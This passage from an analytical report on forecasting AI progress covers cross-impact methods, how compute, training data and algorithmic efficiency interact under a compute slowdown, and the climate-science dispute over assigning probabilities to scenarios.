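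They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency. The published set also had too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development, judging by how many such combinations scored well. This matters to anyone using the set to prepare for climate change, because the missing futures are among the more damaging.

The result doesn't show that those futures were likely. Consistency means only that the parts of a combination support each other, according to the people who scored the links, and the world can stay in an inconsistent combination for years. The test is more useful for finding neglected futures than for choosing between those already on the list.

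### Links written out in words

Many scenario teams describe the links between drivers in words instead of scoring them. The narratives in the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios contain dozens of such links.

| Change | Effect | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict disrupts supply chains | Compute is scarce and AI progress slows after 2028 | Open Frontier |
| Compute is scarce | Businesses move to cheaper open models that need less of it | Open Frontier |
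| Investment falls | Safety research has less money | Slow Burn |
| AI stays weak at open-ended tasks | Job losses are mostly confined to junior and routine roles | Slow Burn |
| China is close behind the United States | Safety gets less priority and adoption speeds up | Take-Off |

A written description of a link can explain how it works, which a score of +2 doesn't. The second row says that scarce compute spreads open models because a business that can't afford the best model looks for one that is good enough. From this, a reader can see that the link would weaken if open models stopped improving. But written descriptions leave the strength of a link vague, and they don't determine the combined effect of two links that act in opposite directions.

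The office also had to decide which links to treat as part of a single driver. It moved constraints such as compute and data into its capability uncertainty because they affect capability more directly than they affect access to AI. It also separated job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with the effect of that use on employment. A scenario can therefore have widespread use and few job losses, as when AI mostly helps workers do their existing jobs.

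The most influential link in the set is the assumption that higher capability generally brings higher adoption. The office reasons that more reliable AI has more uses and that people trust it more. It adds that fewer people might lose their jobs if adoption stayed low despite higher capability. The assumption therefore affects two of the six uncertainties.

It is reasonable to assume that adoption tends to rise with capability, but the link is loose even in the published set. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but score 1 and about 3 for adoption. In a cross-impact balance analysis, high capability might contribute +2 to high adoption and strict liability laws −3. High capability with low adoption would then pass the consistency test wherever such laws exist. A ministry planning for job losses should add that combination to the five scenarios, because it could otherwise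 prepare for a wave of unemployment that the laws would delay.

### Workload, pairs and time

Both cross-impact methods need many judgements. Ten events form 90 ordered pairs to judge and forty form 1,560, and Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Cross-impact balances can need more, because each state has its own scores. Ten drivers with three states each need 810 scores.

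Forecasters can reduce the work by first marking which drivers affect each other at all, then scoring only those links. They can also divide the drivers into groups. *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors* splits one large matrix into several smaller ones, using the links to suggest where to divide it. This mainly reduces computation. Twenty drivers with three states each have about 3.5 billion combinations, while two groups of ten have about 59,000 each. The forecaster still has to check that the groups fit together, and splitting works badly if almost every driver affects every other.

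*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* replaces the human panel with AI models that play the experts. This makes a large matrix practical and lets the forecaster repeat the exercise with different instructions to see which scores are unstable. Counting twenty simulated experts as twenty independent opinions would be a mistake, since they may share the same training and errors. Human experts could usefully focus on the few scores that change the result, such as the effect of scarce chips on efficiency in the small example.

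Another objection is that both methods consider only pairs of events, although three or more may interact. Fully describing how ten events combine takes 1,023 separate probabilities (one for each of the 1,024 combinations, less one because they add up to 1). The individual and paired probabilities supply only 55, so even coherent judgements about pairs leave the probability of a whole scenario largely undetermined. Gordon accepts this, but notes that asking about larger groups would greatly increase the work.

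Considering drivers in pairs is less limiting in cross-impact balances, because the method adds the scores. For example, a large training run needs both chips and power. The forecaster can represent this by giving a large run +1 for ample chips, +1 for ample power and −2 for a shortage of either. If both are ample, the total is +2. If only one is scarce, the total is −1 and the small run scores higher. A link that reverses direction depending on a third factor is harder to represent and usually requires an additional driver.

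The weak treatment of time is harder to fix. The simple form of cross-impact analysis settles each event once, so an event settled later can't change one settled earlier. Cross-impact balances find consistent combinations but don't show how long it takes to reach them. In the small example, rising investment promotes fast chip growth however late the investment comes. But chip plants take so long to build that investment starting in 2028 will probably add no chips from new plants by 2030.

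*How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* recommends cross-impact balances over the straight-line trends used in many energy scenarios, because the main variables have changed direction sharply in the past. A later paper, *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023), proposes a version that covers several consecutive periods. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* runs the method repeatedly from 2025 to 2050 with random variation, and each run produces a sequence of linked scenarios instead of a single end state. These versions can show a shortage followed by a recovery, but someone still has to judge how long each step takes.

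Cross-impact analysis is worth using to get better probabilities only if people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones, and Gordon writes that nobody has proved this. The case for using it to expose contradictions in the experts' estimates is stronger, because the arithmetic reveals them whether or not the experts are good forecasters.

### When a simulation model is worth its cost

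A **simulation model** represents the links between drivers as equations and calculates the drivers step by step, so it can handle delays and feedback that a table of scores can't. A model of the chip industry might track orders, plants under construction, output and prices each quarter. A shortage would raise prices, and higher prices would lead companies to order new plants. Those plants would start producing some years later, perhaps when demand had already weakened.

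Such a model takes a lot of work because the forecaster has to give every link a unit, a strength and a delay, test the model against past data, and keep it up to date. If the strengths are guesses, the model can turn a rough opinion into a smooth curve that readers trust too much. It is worth the effort when measurements exist for the main links, the timing of feedback could change the answer, and a decision depends on that answer.

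Before building anything, the forecaster can check whether a link matters by running the response rule with the weakest and strongest plausible versions of the link. In the slow-compute case, the two versions give 1,296× and 256×. These differ by a factor of about five, well above the example's threshold of two, so the forecaster should write an equation for the link between compute and efficiency. If the results had been 1,296× and 1,000×, a sentence in the assumption record would have been enough.

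Forecasters can use different methods for different drivers. Gordon thought combining cross-impact analysis with simulation was one of the method's most promising uses, because it brings outside events into a model that would otherwise run on fixed assumptions. For example, a forecaster could use equations for chip output and prices, where there are data, and a small cross-impact matrix for export rules, war and recession. Each run would first draw a set of events from the matrix and then calculate their effect on the supply of chips.

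## Compute, data and algorithmic progress as linked drivers

In the slow-compute case, training compute grows 2× a year instead of 4×. If algorithmic efficiency still grows 3× a year, effective compute in 2030 is 1,296 times its 2026 level. But a developer with fewer chips than it planned for also needs less data, runs fewer experiments and may earn less from its models. If efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, to about 1.7× a year, effective compute reaches only 144 times its 2026 level. Researchers disagree about how closely efficiency follows compute, and they have little data.

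### How much data a larger run needs

A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and for them N counts only the parameters in use.

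A developer can spend the same compute on a large model trained on few tokens or a small model trained on many. The **compute-optimal** split produces the best model for a fixed amount of compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase model size faster than data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts this correction as an algorithmic innovation.

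If parameters and data both grow by a factor of k, compute grows by k², so data grows with the square root of compute. The main projection has 256 times the compute and needs about 16 times the data, while the slow-compute case has 16 times the compute and needs 4 times the data.

By a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 41 trillion tokens. The 2030 run would need about 650 trillion in the main projection and about 160 trillion in the slow-compute case. Epoch AI's low estimate of the data available by 2030 was 400 trillion tokens, which would limit the main projection but not the slow-compute case. A case that combines slow compute with scarce data may therefore be no worse than slow compute alone.

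### Turning compute into data

A developer that runs short of human-written text can have an existing model generate additional training text. Generating a token with a model of N parameters takes about 2N operations, because the model only makes predictions. If the generating model is as large as the one in training, producing D tokens takes 2ND operations, which adds a third to the 6ND needed for training. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation takes 20ND and the total rises to 26ND, more than four times the compute for training alone. Making up for a data shortage with synthetic text can therefore require more compute.

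Reinforcement learning also uses compute to produce training data. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, and a program checks the result. Training on these attempts then makes the successful kinds more likely. However, compute alone doesn't supply good tasks or reliable ways to check the answers. These are easier to find in mathematics than in business strategy, where a decision may take years to prove right or wrong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise finds that data limits vary substantially between domains.

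In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think that better filtering of web text probably gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep expanding the data they use in later stages of training. AI systems could also help design practice tasks for those stages.

Slower compute growth needn't cause a shortage of synthetic data. The compute needed to generate the data depends on N × D (parameters times training tokens), as training compute does, so a smaller run needs proportionally less compute for both. A shortage of good practice tasks would be a separate problem, and more chips wouldn't solve it.

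The forecaster has to decide whether generating data counts as part of the largest run. If a run uses 26ND of compute in total but only the 6ND used for training is reported, the run looks about a quarter of its actual size. The forecaster can then mistake the missing compute for algorithmic progress, because the model scores better than its reported compute would suggest.

### Compute as an input to research

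Researchers use computing power to test new methods, so they may find fewer improvements if they can run fewer experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this idea to forecast METR's time horizon.

They start with two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y a function of effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

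Y = F(A × C).

The second describes research. E is the compute spent on experiments, and λ and β are positive constants:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments speed up progress, but higher efficiency slows it because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

Suppose that experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If efficiency grows too slowly, E^λ pulls ahead of A^β and progress speeds up. If efficiency grows too fast, A^β pulls ahead and progress slows down. The growth rate settles where the two grow equally fast:

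growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly factor. Growing 2× a year is therefore half as much growth as 4× a year, since two doublings make 4×.

Now suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, and that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute.

If γ is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

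In the running example, compute grows 4× a year and efficiency grows 3×, so λ ÷ β is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.79. When compute growth drops to 2× a year, efficiency growth drops to √3×, or about 1.73×.

Experimental compute is the only research input in this model, which leaves out both researchers and AI systems that could do their work. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. If experimental compute stays fixed, progress keeps slowing however capable the AI becomes. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that treating compute as the only input is contestable and say that the model stops applying if such an acceleration begins.

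They also included human researchers in the analysis. Using an estimate of how much labour matters at OpenAI, and staff growth of 1.6× a year, they found that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Slower compute growth would therefore still slow time-horizon growth considerably, at least while the number of researchers grows at that pace, though AI researchers might multiply much faster.

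The assumption that training and experimental compute grow together can also fail, because a developer can move chips from one to the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. Suppose a developer starts with that split and its total compute doubles each year. It could still enlarge its biggest run 4× a year for three years by raising the run's share from 10% to 80%. Compute for experiments would grow only 1.8× over that period, compared with 8× if the shares had stayed the same. The slowdown would then affect efficiency first, and someone tracking only the size of the largest run would miss it.

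### How well the model fits

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when time horizon and training compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Lines for different sets of algorithms should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. For most of the 30 data points, they estimated the time horizon from benchmark scores instead of measuring it directly.

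After Whitfill and colleagues allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The gains levelled off among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same dataset, so the larger models had no additional data. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that a compute-optimal run would have needed to reach the same training error, which raised the share explained to 94.9%.

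A curve that bends downwards fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972. If returns to compute are falling, a slowdown causes longer delays. It delays the date for a one-week time horizon by seven years in the curved version, compared with two in the straight one.

These tests concern only the first equation. They support a steady relation between compute and time horizon when the algorithms stay the same, but they can't show whether slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress. The claim that it does depends on the second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues took from a standard economic model of research.

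The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs to 2030, as reported in the press. Projected compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. This moves the date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because AI reaches them later, after more years of slow compute growth.

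### What METR's later readings change

The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles about every seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR figures from 2026 that put the doubling time at four to seven months. If it has fallen from seven months to four, the exponential growth rate has risen by three-quarters. Under the proportional model, the exponential growth rate of compute would have to rise by the same proportion, taking growth from 4× a year to about 11×, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5× a year.

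Something else has probably sped up as well. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in their own capability measure in 2024 and thought reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were a likely cause of the faster progress that followed. A new method like this can raise the time horizon without a change in compute growth. Compute may still matter as much as the model implies, but a constant ratio between its growth rate and that of the time horizon is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

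Faster progress also changes which milestones a slowdown can delay. The Government Office for Science put the coding time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. If a month of work is 167 hours, a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away. AI would reach it in mid-2027 at four months per doubling, or in the spring of 2028 at seven. Both dates are at or before the point where OpenAI's projected compute growth slows, so the slowdown might hardly affect this milestone, though it would still delay milestones for longer tasks.

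### Methods that pay off at scale

Slower growth in compute could also reduce efficiency gains even if it didn't affect research, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training transformers and the older LSTM networks at several small sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

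The paper then extrapolates to the scale of large training runs in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and breaks down the efficiency gains since LSTMs at that scale.

| Source of gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Larger in bigger runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other innovations in the total | 2.6× | Little or no sign of it |
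| All together | About 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20×.

The 88% depends on extending trends from very small models to runs far larger than any in the experiments. The two innovations still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers is 25% larger or smaller than estimated. The reconstructed total is also 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000×. Even if methods that work equally well at any scale explained that whole gap, the two innovations would account for over 70% of the logarithmic gain. The data stop in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

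The estimated rate of efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant 2× advantage over ordinary transformers. The running example measures efficiency against the methods of 2026, so a rate calculated from an old baseline could overstate how much developers will gain by 2030.

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple model of the extreme case, in which

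capability = min(A, C) × C.

Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Suppose, for the running example, that algorithmic progress (A) and training compute (C) both start at 1 in 2026, and that capability is C multiplied by the smaller of A and C. In the main projection, A reaches 81 and C reaches 256, so capability is 81 × 256 = 20,736, the same as the usual A × C. In the slow-compute case, A still reaches 81 but C reaches only 16, so capability is 16 × 16 = 256 instead of 81 × 16 = 1,296.

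The result depends on how much more compute the 2026 run has than its algorithms need, which nobody has measured. If it has more than five times what they need, the limit doesn't bind by 2030 and the answer is again 1,296.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that researchers may have favoured methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The past link between scale and efficiency could then weaken just when the forecaster relies on it.

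### Researchers in place of experiments

People who expect algorithmic progress to survive a compute slowdown argue that research labour, human or AI, can make up for running fewer experiments. Researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones, or use small runs to predict the results of large ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at close to full scale.

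The **elasticity of substitution** measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, extra labour can keep increasing research output even when compute is scarce. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps how much extra labour can achieve.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and they measured how much more of it firms used per employee in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that firms use six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. If that is right, labour and compute are good substitutes.

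Another estimate is based on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

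The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, so they set research compute, a central variable, to a third of training compute for every firm and year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

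Even in the pessimistic version, efficiency gains don't necessarily slow in proportion to compute growth. The number of large experiments a firm can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to the size of its largest run. If both grow half as fast as before, the firm can run as many of these experiments as it would have otherwise. The number falls if the firm takes chips from research to protect its largest run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* identifies the same unknown, which is whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

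#### AI as research labour

Tadepalli examines what AI labour could do with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. AI systems need to take over a growing share of research tasks and do more of each task per unit of computing power. If only the share grows, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and if only the output per unit grows, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress.

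Each condition holds if its return is above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the quantity in question. The central estimate is 3.45 for the first condition (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the second (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and in those simulations AI progress accelerated without any extra chips.

Tadepalli's model covers the computing power that runs AI researchers but deliberately leaves out the computing power their experiments would need, so its 49% isn't the probability that algorithmic progress would survive a compute slowdown. The model's substitution figure of 0.61 applies between different research tasks, so it can't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The result also depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations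 in the fifth with the slowest gains, and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strongly AI now feeds back into AI research. They found that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI in 2026. Spread over the index's 16-point rise since early 2025, that is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high because it is self-reported, but the effect of each point also seems to be growing.

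Some direct evidence comes from a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and they kept finding improvements for longer. This is only one optimisation task, and better agents might do better, but the result suggests that spending more on AI labour cannot yet fully replace other research inputs.

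These studies are mostly about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. The slow-compute branch depends on the less demanding question of whether AI labour could offset part of a compute slowdown, which it could do without starting that acceleration. If AI helps researchers get more from each experiment, the proportional result of 144× is too low.

### From revenue to investment to compute

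Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which leads to better models. The same loop can make a slowdown worse. Suppose that a chip shortage leaves a developer with 10% less computing power than it planned. Its models are weaker, revenue disappoints, and it cuts its next order of chips by a further 5% of the original plan. If each later cut is half the size of the one before, the total shortfall approaches 20%. If each cut were as large as the last, the shortfall would keep growing. (These figures are invented.)

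Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a loop by multiplying three quantities: how much capability rises with compute, how much revenue or investment rises with capability, and how much compute that money buys. The second is the hardest to estimate. AI companies' revenue has been growing about 3× a year, but outside investors provide much of the money the companies spend. A disappointing model could reduce funding before it affects sales, while optimistic investors could keep paying for chips through a bad year.

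The loop takes time, because companies have to raise money, order chips and build data centres. It may complete only a few cycles in a four-year forecast, and Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback to be slower than feedback within research. The loop also makes compute depend on algorithms. If efficiency gains stop in 2027, models improve more slowly, investors may spend less, and the largest run in 2030 may be smaller than in the main projection. A branch in which only efficiency slows is also a side case, with the same weakness as the slow-compute branch.

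Published models differ in which parts of this loop they include. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, combines a model of AI development with a model of the wider economy. It calculates the growth of compute from investment, which responds to the profits from automation. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists GATE among forecasts that assume efficiency improves smoothly regardless of the level of compute.

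The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, takes the growth of computing power and human research staff as given and calculates how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. According to Tadepalli, the group's modelling combines all research effort into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one.

A forecaster could estimate how a chip shortage would affect algorithmic progress by entering a slower path for computing power in the AI Futures Model. The estimate would leave out any fall in investment that followed. GATE is better suited to a slowdown that begins with investors, because the forecaster can change the assumptions about what drives investment and see how much computing power results.

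### The linked slow-compute branch

The running example needs a rule for how far efficiency follows compute. A simple one splits efficiency growth into a part that slows in proportion to compute and a part that continues as before. Compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year, which is half as much on the logarithmic scale. If all of efficiency growth follows compute, it also halves, from 3× to 1.73× a year. Effective compute then reaches

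(2 × √3)⁴ = 16 × 9 = 144 times the 2026 level.

If half of efficiency growth follows compute, efficiency growth falls by a quarter on the logarithmic scale. Over four years, efficiency then grows by a factor of 3³ = 27 instead of 3⁴ = 81, and effective compute grows by a factor of 16 × 27 = 432.

The last column below shows what each result would mean for the time horizon. It uses the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%.

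| Case | Efficiency growth | Effective compute in 2030 | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main projection | 3× a year | 20,736× | 7 months |
| Slow compute, efficiency unaffected | 3× a year | 1,296× | 10 months |
| Slow compute, half of efficiency growth follows | 2.3× a year | 432× | 12 months |
| Slow compute, all of efficiency growth follows | 1.7× a year | 144× | 15 months |

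The main projection's seven-month doubling time matches METR's older trend. A forecaster who accepts the more recent four-month estimates would have to shorten every figure in that column, and should trust the differences between rows more than the figures themselves.

Compute and algorithmic efficiency are probably linked, because experiments need chips and several important methods have worked better at larger scale. The evidence doesn't establish that the link is fully proportional, since that result comes from a model that leaves out research labour, and the best available estimates of substitution between compute and labour contradict each other. 432× is therefore a reasonable central case for the branch, with 144× and 1,296× shown beside it.

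Knowing the cause of the slowdown would justify moving away from that centre. If investors withdraw, 144× becomes more plausible, because adding labour to Whitfill and colleagues' model makes no difference when labour and compute slow down together. If export rules are the cause, the result should be nearer 1,296×. To offset the slowdown completely, efficiency would have to grow 6× a year, because 2 × 6 gives the same 12× as the main projection. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for recent progress is also 6×, but developers achieved that while compute was growing fast.

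The date of the slowdown matters as much as it did in the side case. If compute grows 4× a year until 2028 and 2× a year after that, and efficiency growth slows in full proportion from 3× to √3× a year, effective compute grows 12² × (2 × √3)² = 1,728 times by 2030. If efficiency growth is unaffected, effective compute grows 5,184 times. The lower figure assumes that efficiency growth responds at once, although Whitfill and colleagues expect a lag of some months.

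The largest run in 2030 uses about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in all three slow-compute rows, so a power company interested only in the electricity for that run can ignore the link and use the side case. A government that wants to know what AI systems will be able to do has to include the link, because its answer varies by a factor of nine across these rows. In the assumption record, the efficiency row for this branch should give 2.3× a year with a range of 1.7× to 3×, name the assumed cause of the slowdown, and list the source of the central value as judgement.

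## Whether and how to give the branches probabilities

A slowdown in compute would cut the main projection from 20,736× to about 432×, so anyone acting on the forecast will want to know how likely a slowdown is. Some forecasters give each branch a probability, while others refuse on principle.

### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate researchers publicly debated whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* contained 40 scenarios and argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. The IPCC used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the next century, also without likelihoods. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the range was controversial because the previous upper end was 3.5°C. Some combinations of assumptions that led to high emissions, such as rapid growth in both population and income per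 person, also seemed less likely than others.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that people had to assess how likely global warming was in order to combat it. He and his allies expected that users who weren't given probabilities would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Experts' probabilities would also be subjective, but the IPCC notes the argument that experts can use established techniques to control well-known biases, and that policymakers working alone would lack those techniques.

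Something like this happened within months. To estimate the probability of different amounts of warming, Wigley and Raper (2001) needed a probability for each emissions scenario. The special report supplied none, so they assumed that all 35 scenarios they used were equally likely, and arrived at a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. The result of equal weighting depends on how the scenario writers happened to divide up the future, because a storyline with twice as many scenarios counts twice as much.

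Grübler and Nakicenovic, two members of the scenario team, disagreed with Schneider. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that emissions depend on social choices, and that social systems differ fundamentally from the systems natural scientists study. A government can read an emissions forecast and change the emissions, but it can't change how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Others added that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was widely enough accepted to pass the IPCC's review.

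Schneider replied that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for things they can't measure. Part of the disagreement is about what a probability is. If it means how often something happens in repeated trials, outcomes in the year 2100 have none, because 2100 will happen only once. But *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities are not Always Explicitly Distinguished*, a section of an IPCC report, describes even an endless series of identical trials as a device for thinking about uncertainty. A probability can also express how strongly someone believes something, and people can hold such beliefs about social choices.

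Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is strongest when the reader makes the choice. A minister deciding whether to restrict chip exports needs two conditional forecasts, one of what is likely to happen if she restricts them and one of what is likely if she doesn't. She has little use for the probability that she will restrict them. The objection is weaker for a power company, which can't control export rules and has to form some view of how likely they are.

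Dessai and Hulme took a position in between, according to the IPCC. The future could unfold in endless ways, so any exact scenario has almost no chance of happening. But a scenario can represent a cluster of similar futures, and people can judge one cluster more likely than another. In the running example, effective compute will almost certainly not be exactly 20,736 times its 2026 level, so a probability has to apply to a range around that figure.

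### Probabilities inside a storyline

A compromise is to give probabilities within each storyline but none to the storylines themselves. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, applied this to energy use. Economic growth over a century is hard to assign probabilities to, partly because it depends on whether the world economy becomes more integrated. Assuming a storyline in which it does narrows the plausible range of growth rates.

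One study gave each uncertain input of an energy model a range suited to each storyline, then drew values at random from those ranges for 750 runs. Without climate policy, carbon dioxide emissions over the century totalled between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Both differences between storylines and uncertainty within them contributed to that range.

This also guards against combining values that don't belong together, which can happen in simulations that draw every input independently. But van Vuuren and colleagues leave users to decide which storyline suits their question. Someone who needs a single overall probability, such as an insurer setting a price, still has to weight the storylines.

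### The pathway that became "business as usual"

Readers can take a branch published without a likelihood for the expected one, as a later dispute over the climate pathway RCP8.5 shows. In RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modellers shared in the 2010s, greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Many studies called it "business as usual", so readers thought the world was on that path.

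In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this label misleading. RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100. They estimated that existing policies would lead to around 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5, and wanted researchers to present RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year, finding that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of it. The match is weak evidence about the end of the century, because the pathways had hardly diverged by 2020.

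Lawrence (2020) objected to probabilities themselves, arguing that using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis for a climate risk assessment. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall might agree, because they want to know what a very bad outcome would look like, even if it is unlikely. Under Hausfather and Peters's proposal, though, the engineer could still use a branch labelled "unlikely worst case". The label is mainly useful to readers who want to know what to expect.

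Later work has tended to support Hausfather and Peters on the likelihood. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the standard pathways with emissions from probabilistic simulations, and its results suggest that SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is unlikely for the second half of the century. The scenarios designed for CMIP7, the latest round of climate model comparisons, no longer go that high. Their designers also made a judgement about likelihood when they dropped this branch, because they consider such emissions implausible given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends.

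Researchers have also tried to assign probabilities to climate outcomes. The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, describes a study that uses 5,905 estimates of the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide. The study applies two methods, one based on expert assessments of carbon prices and the other on as few assumptions as possible. Their results are consistent, with median warming of around 2.7°C by 2100. Because the two methods share a dataset, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

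### AI scenarios without odds

The main government scenario sets for AI follow Grübler and Nakicenovic in not assigning probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues assign none to the OECD's four scenarios because AI's future path is so uncertain. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 report. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* presents three projections that differ only in the speed of progress and also gives no probabilities.

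The Government Office for Science defends scenarios by citing deep uncertainty. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, use this term for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. They worry that experts' probabilities may describe the world badly and lead people to prepare too narrowly. They also expect policymakers to believe the experts whose odds support what those policymakers already want to do.

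These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure. The office goes further and writes that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities," but data can at least reduce it. For example, METR's time horizon has already passed the OECD's "Progress Stalls" figure for 2030, so anyone who thought that figure likely in 2025 has reason to change their mind.

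Both sets also contain judgements about likelihood. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what performance they expected in 2030, the answers matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", although every expert thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. A reader who sees only the four scenario descriptions might think them equally likely, which would give the two extremes more weight than those answers suggest. The Government Office for Science writes that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and expects a few companies to keep dominating the market for the most advanced AI. One department could read "likely" as 55% and another as 90%.

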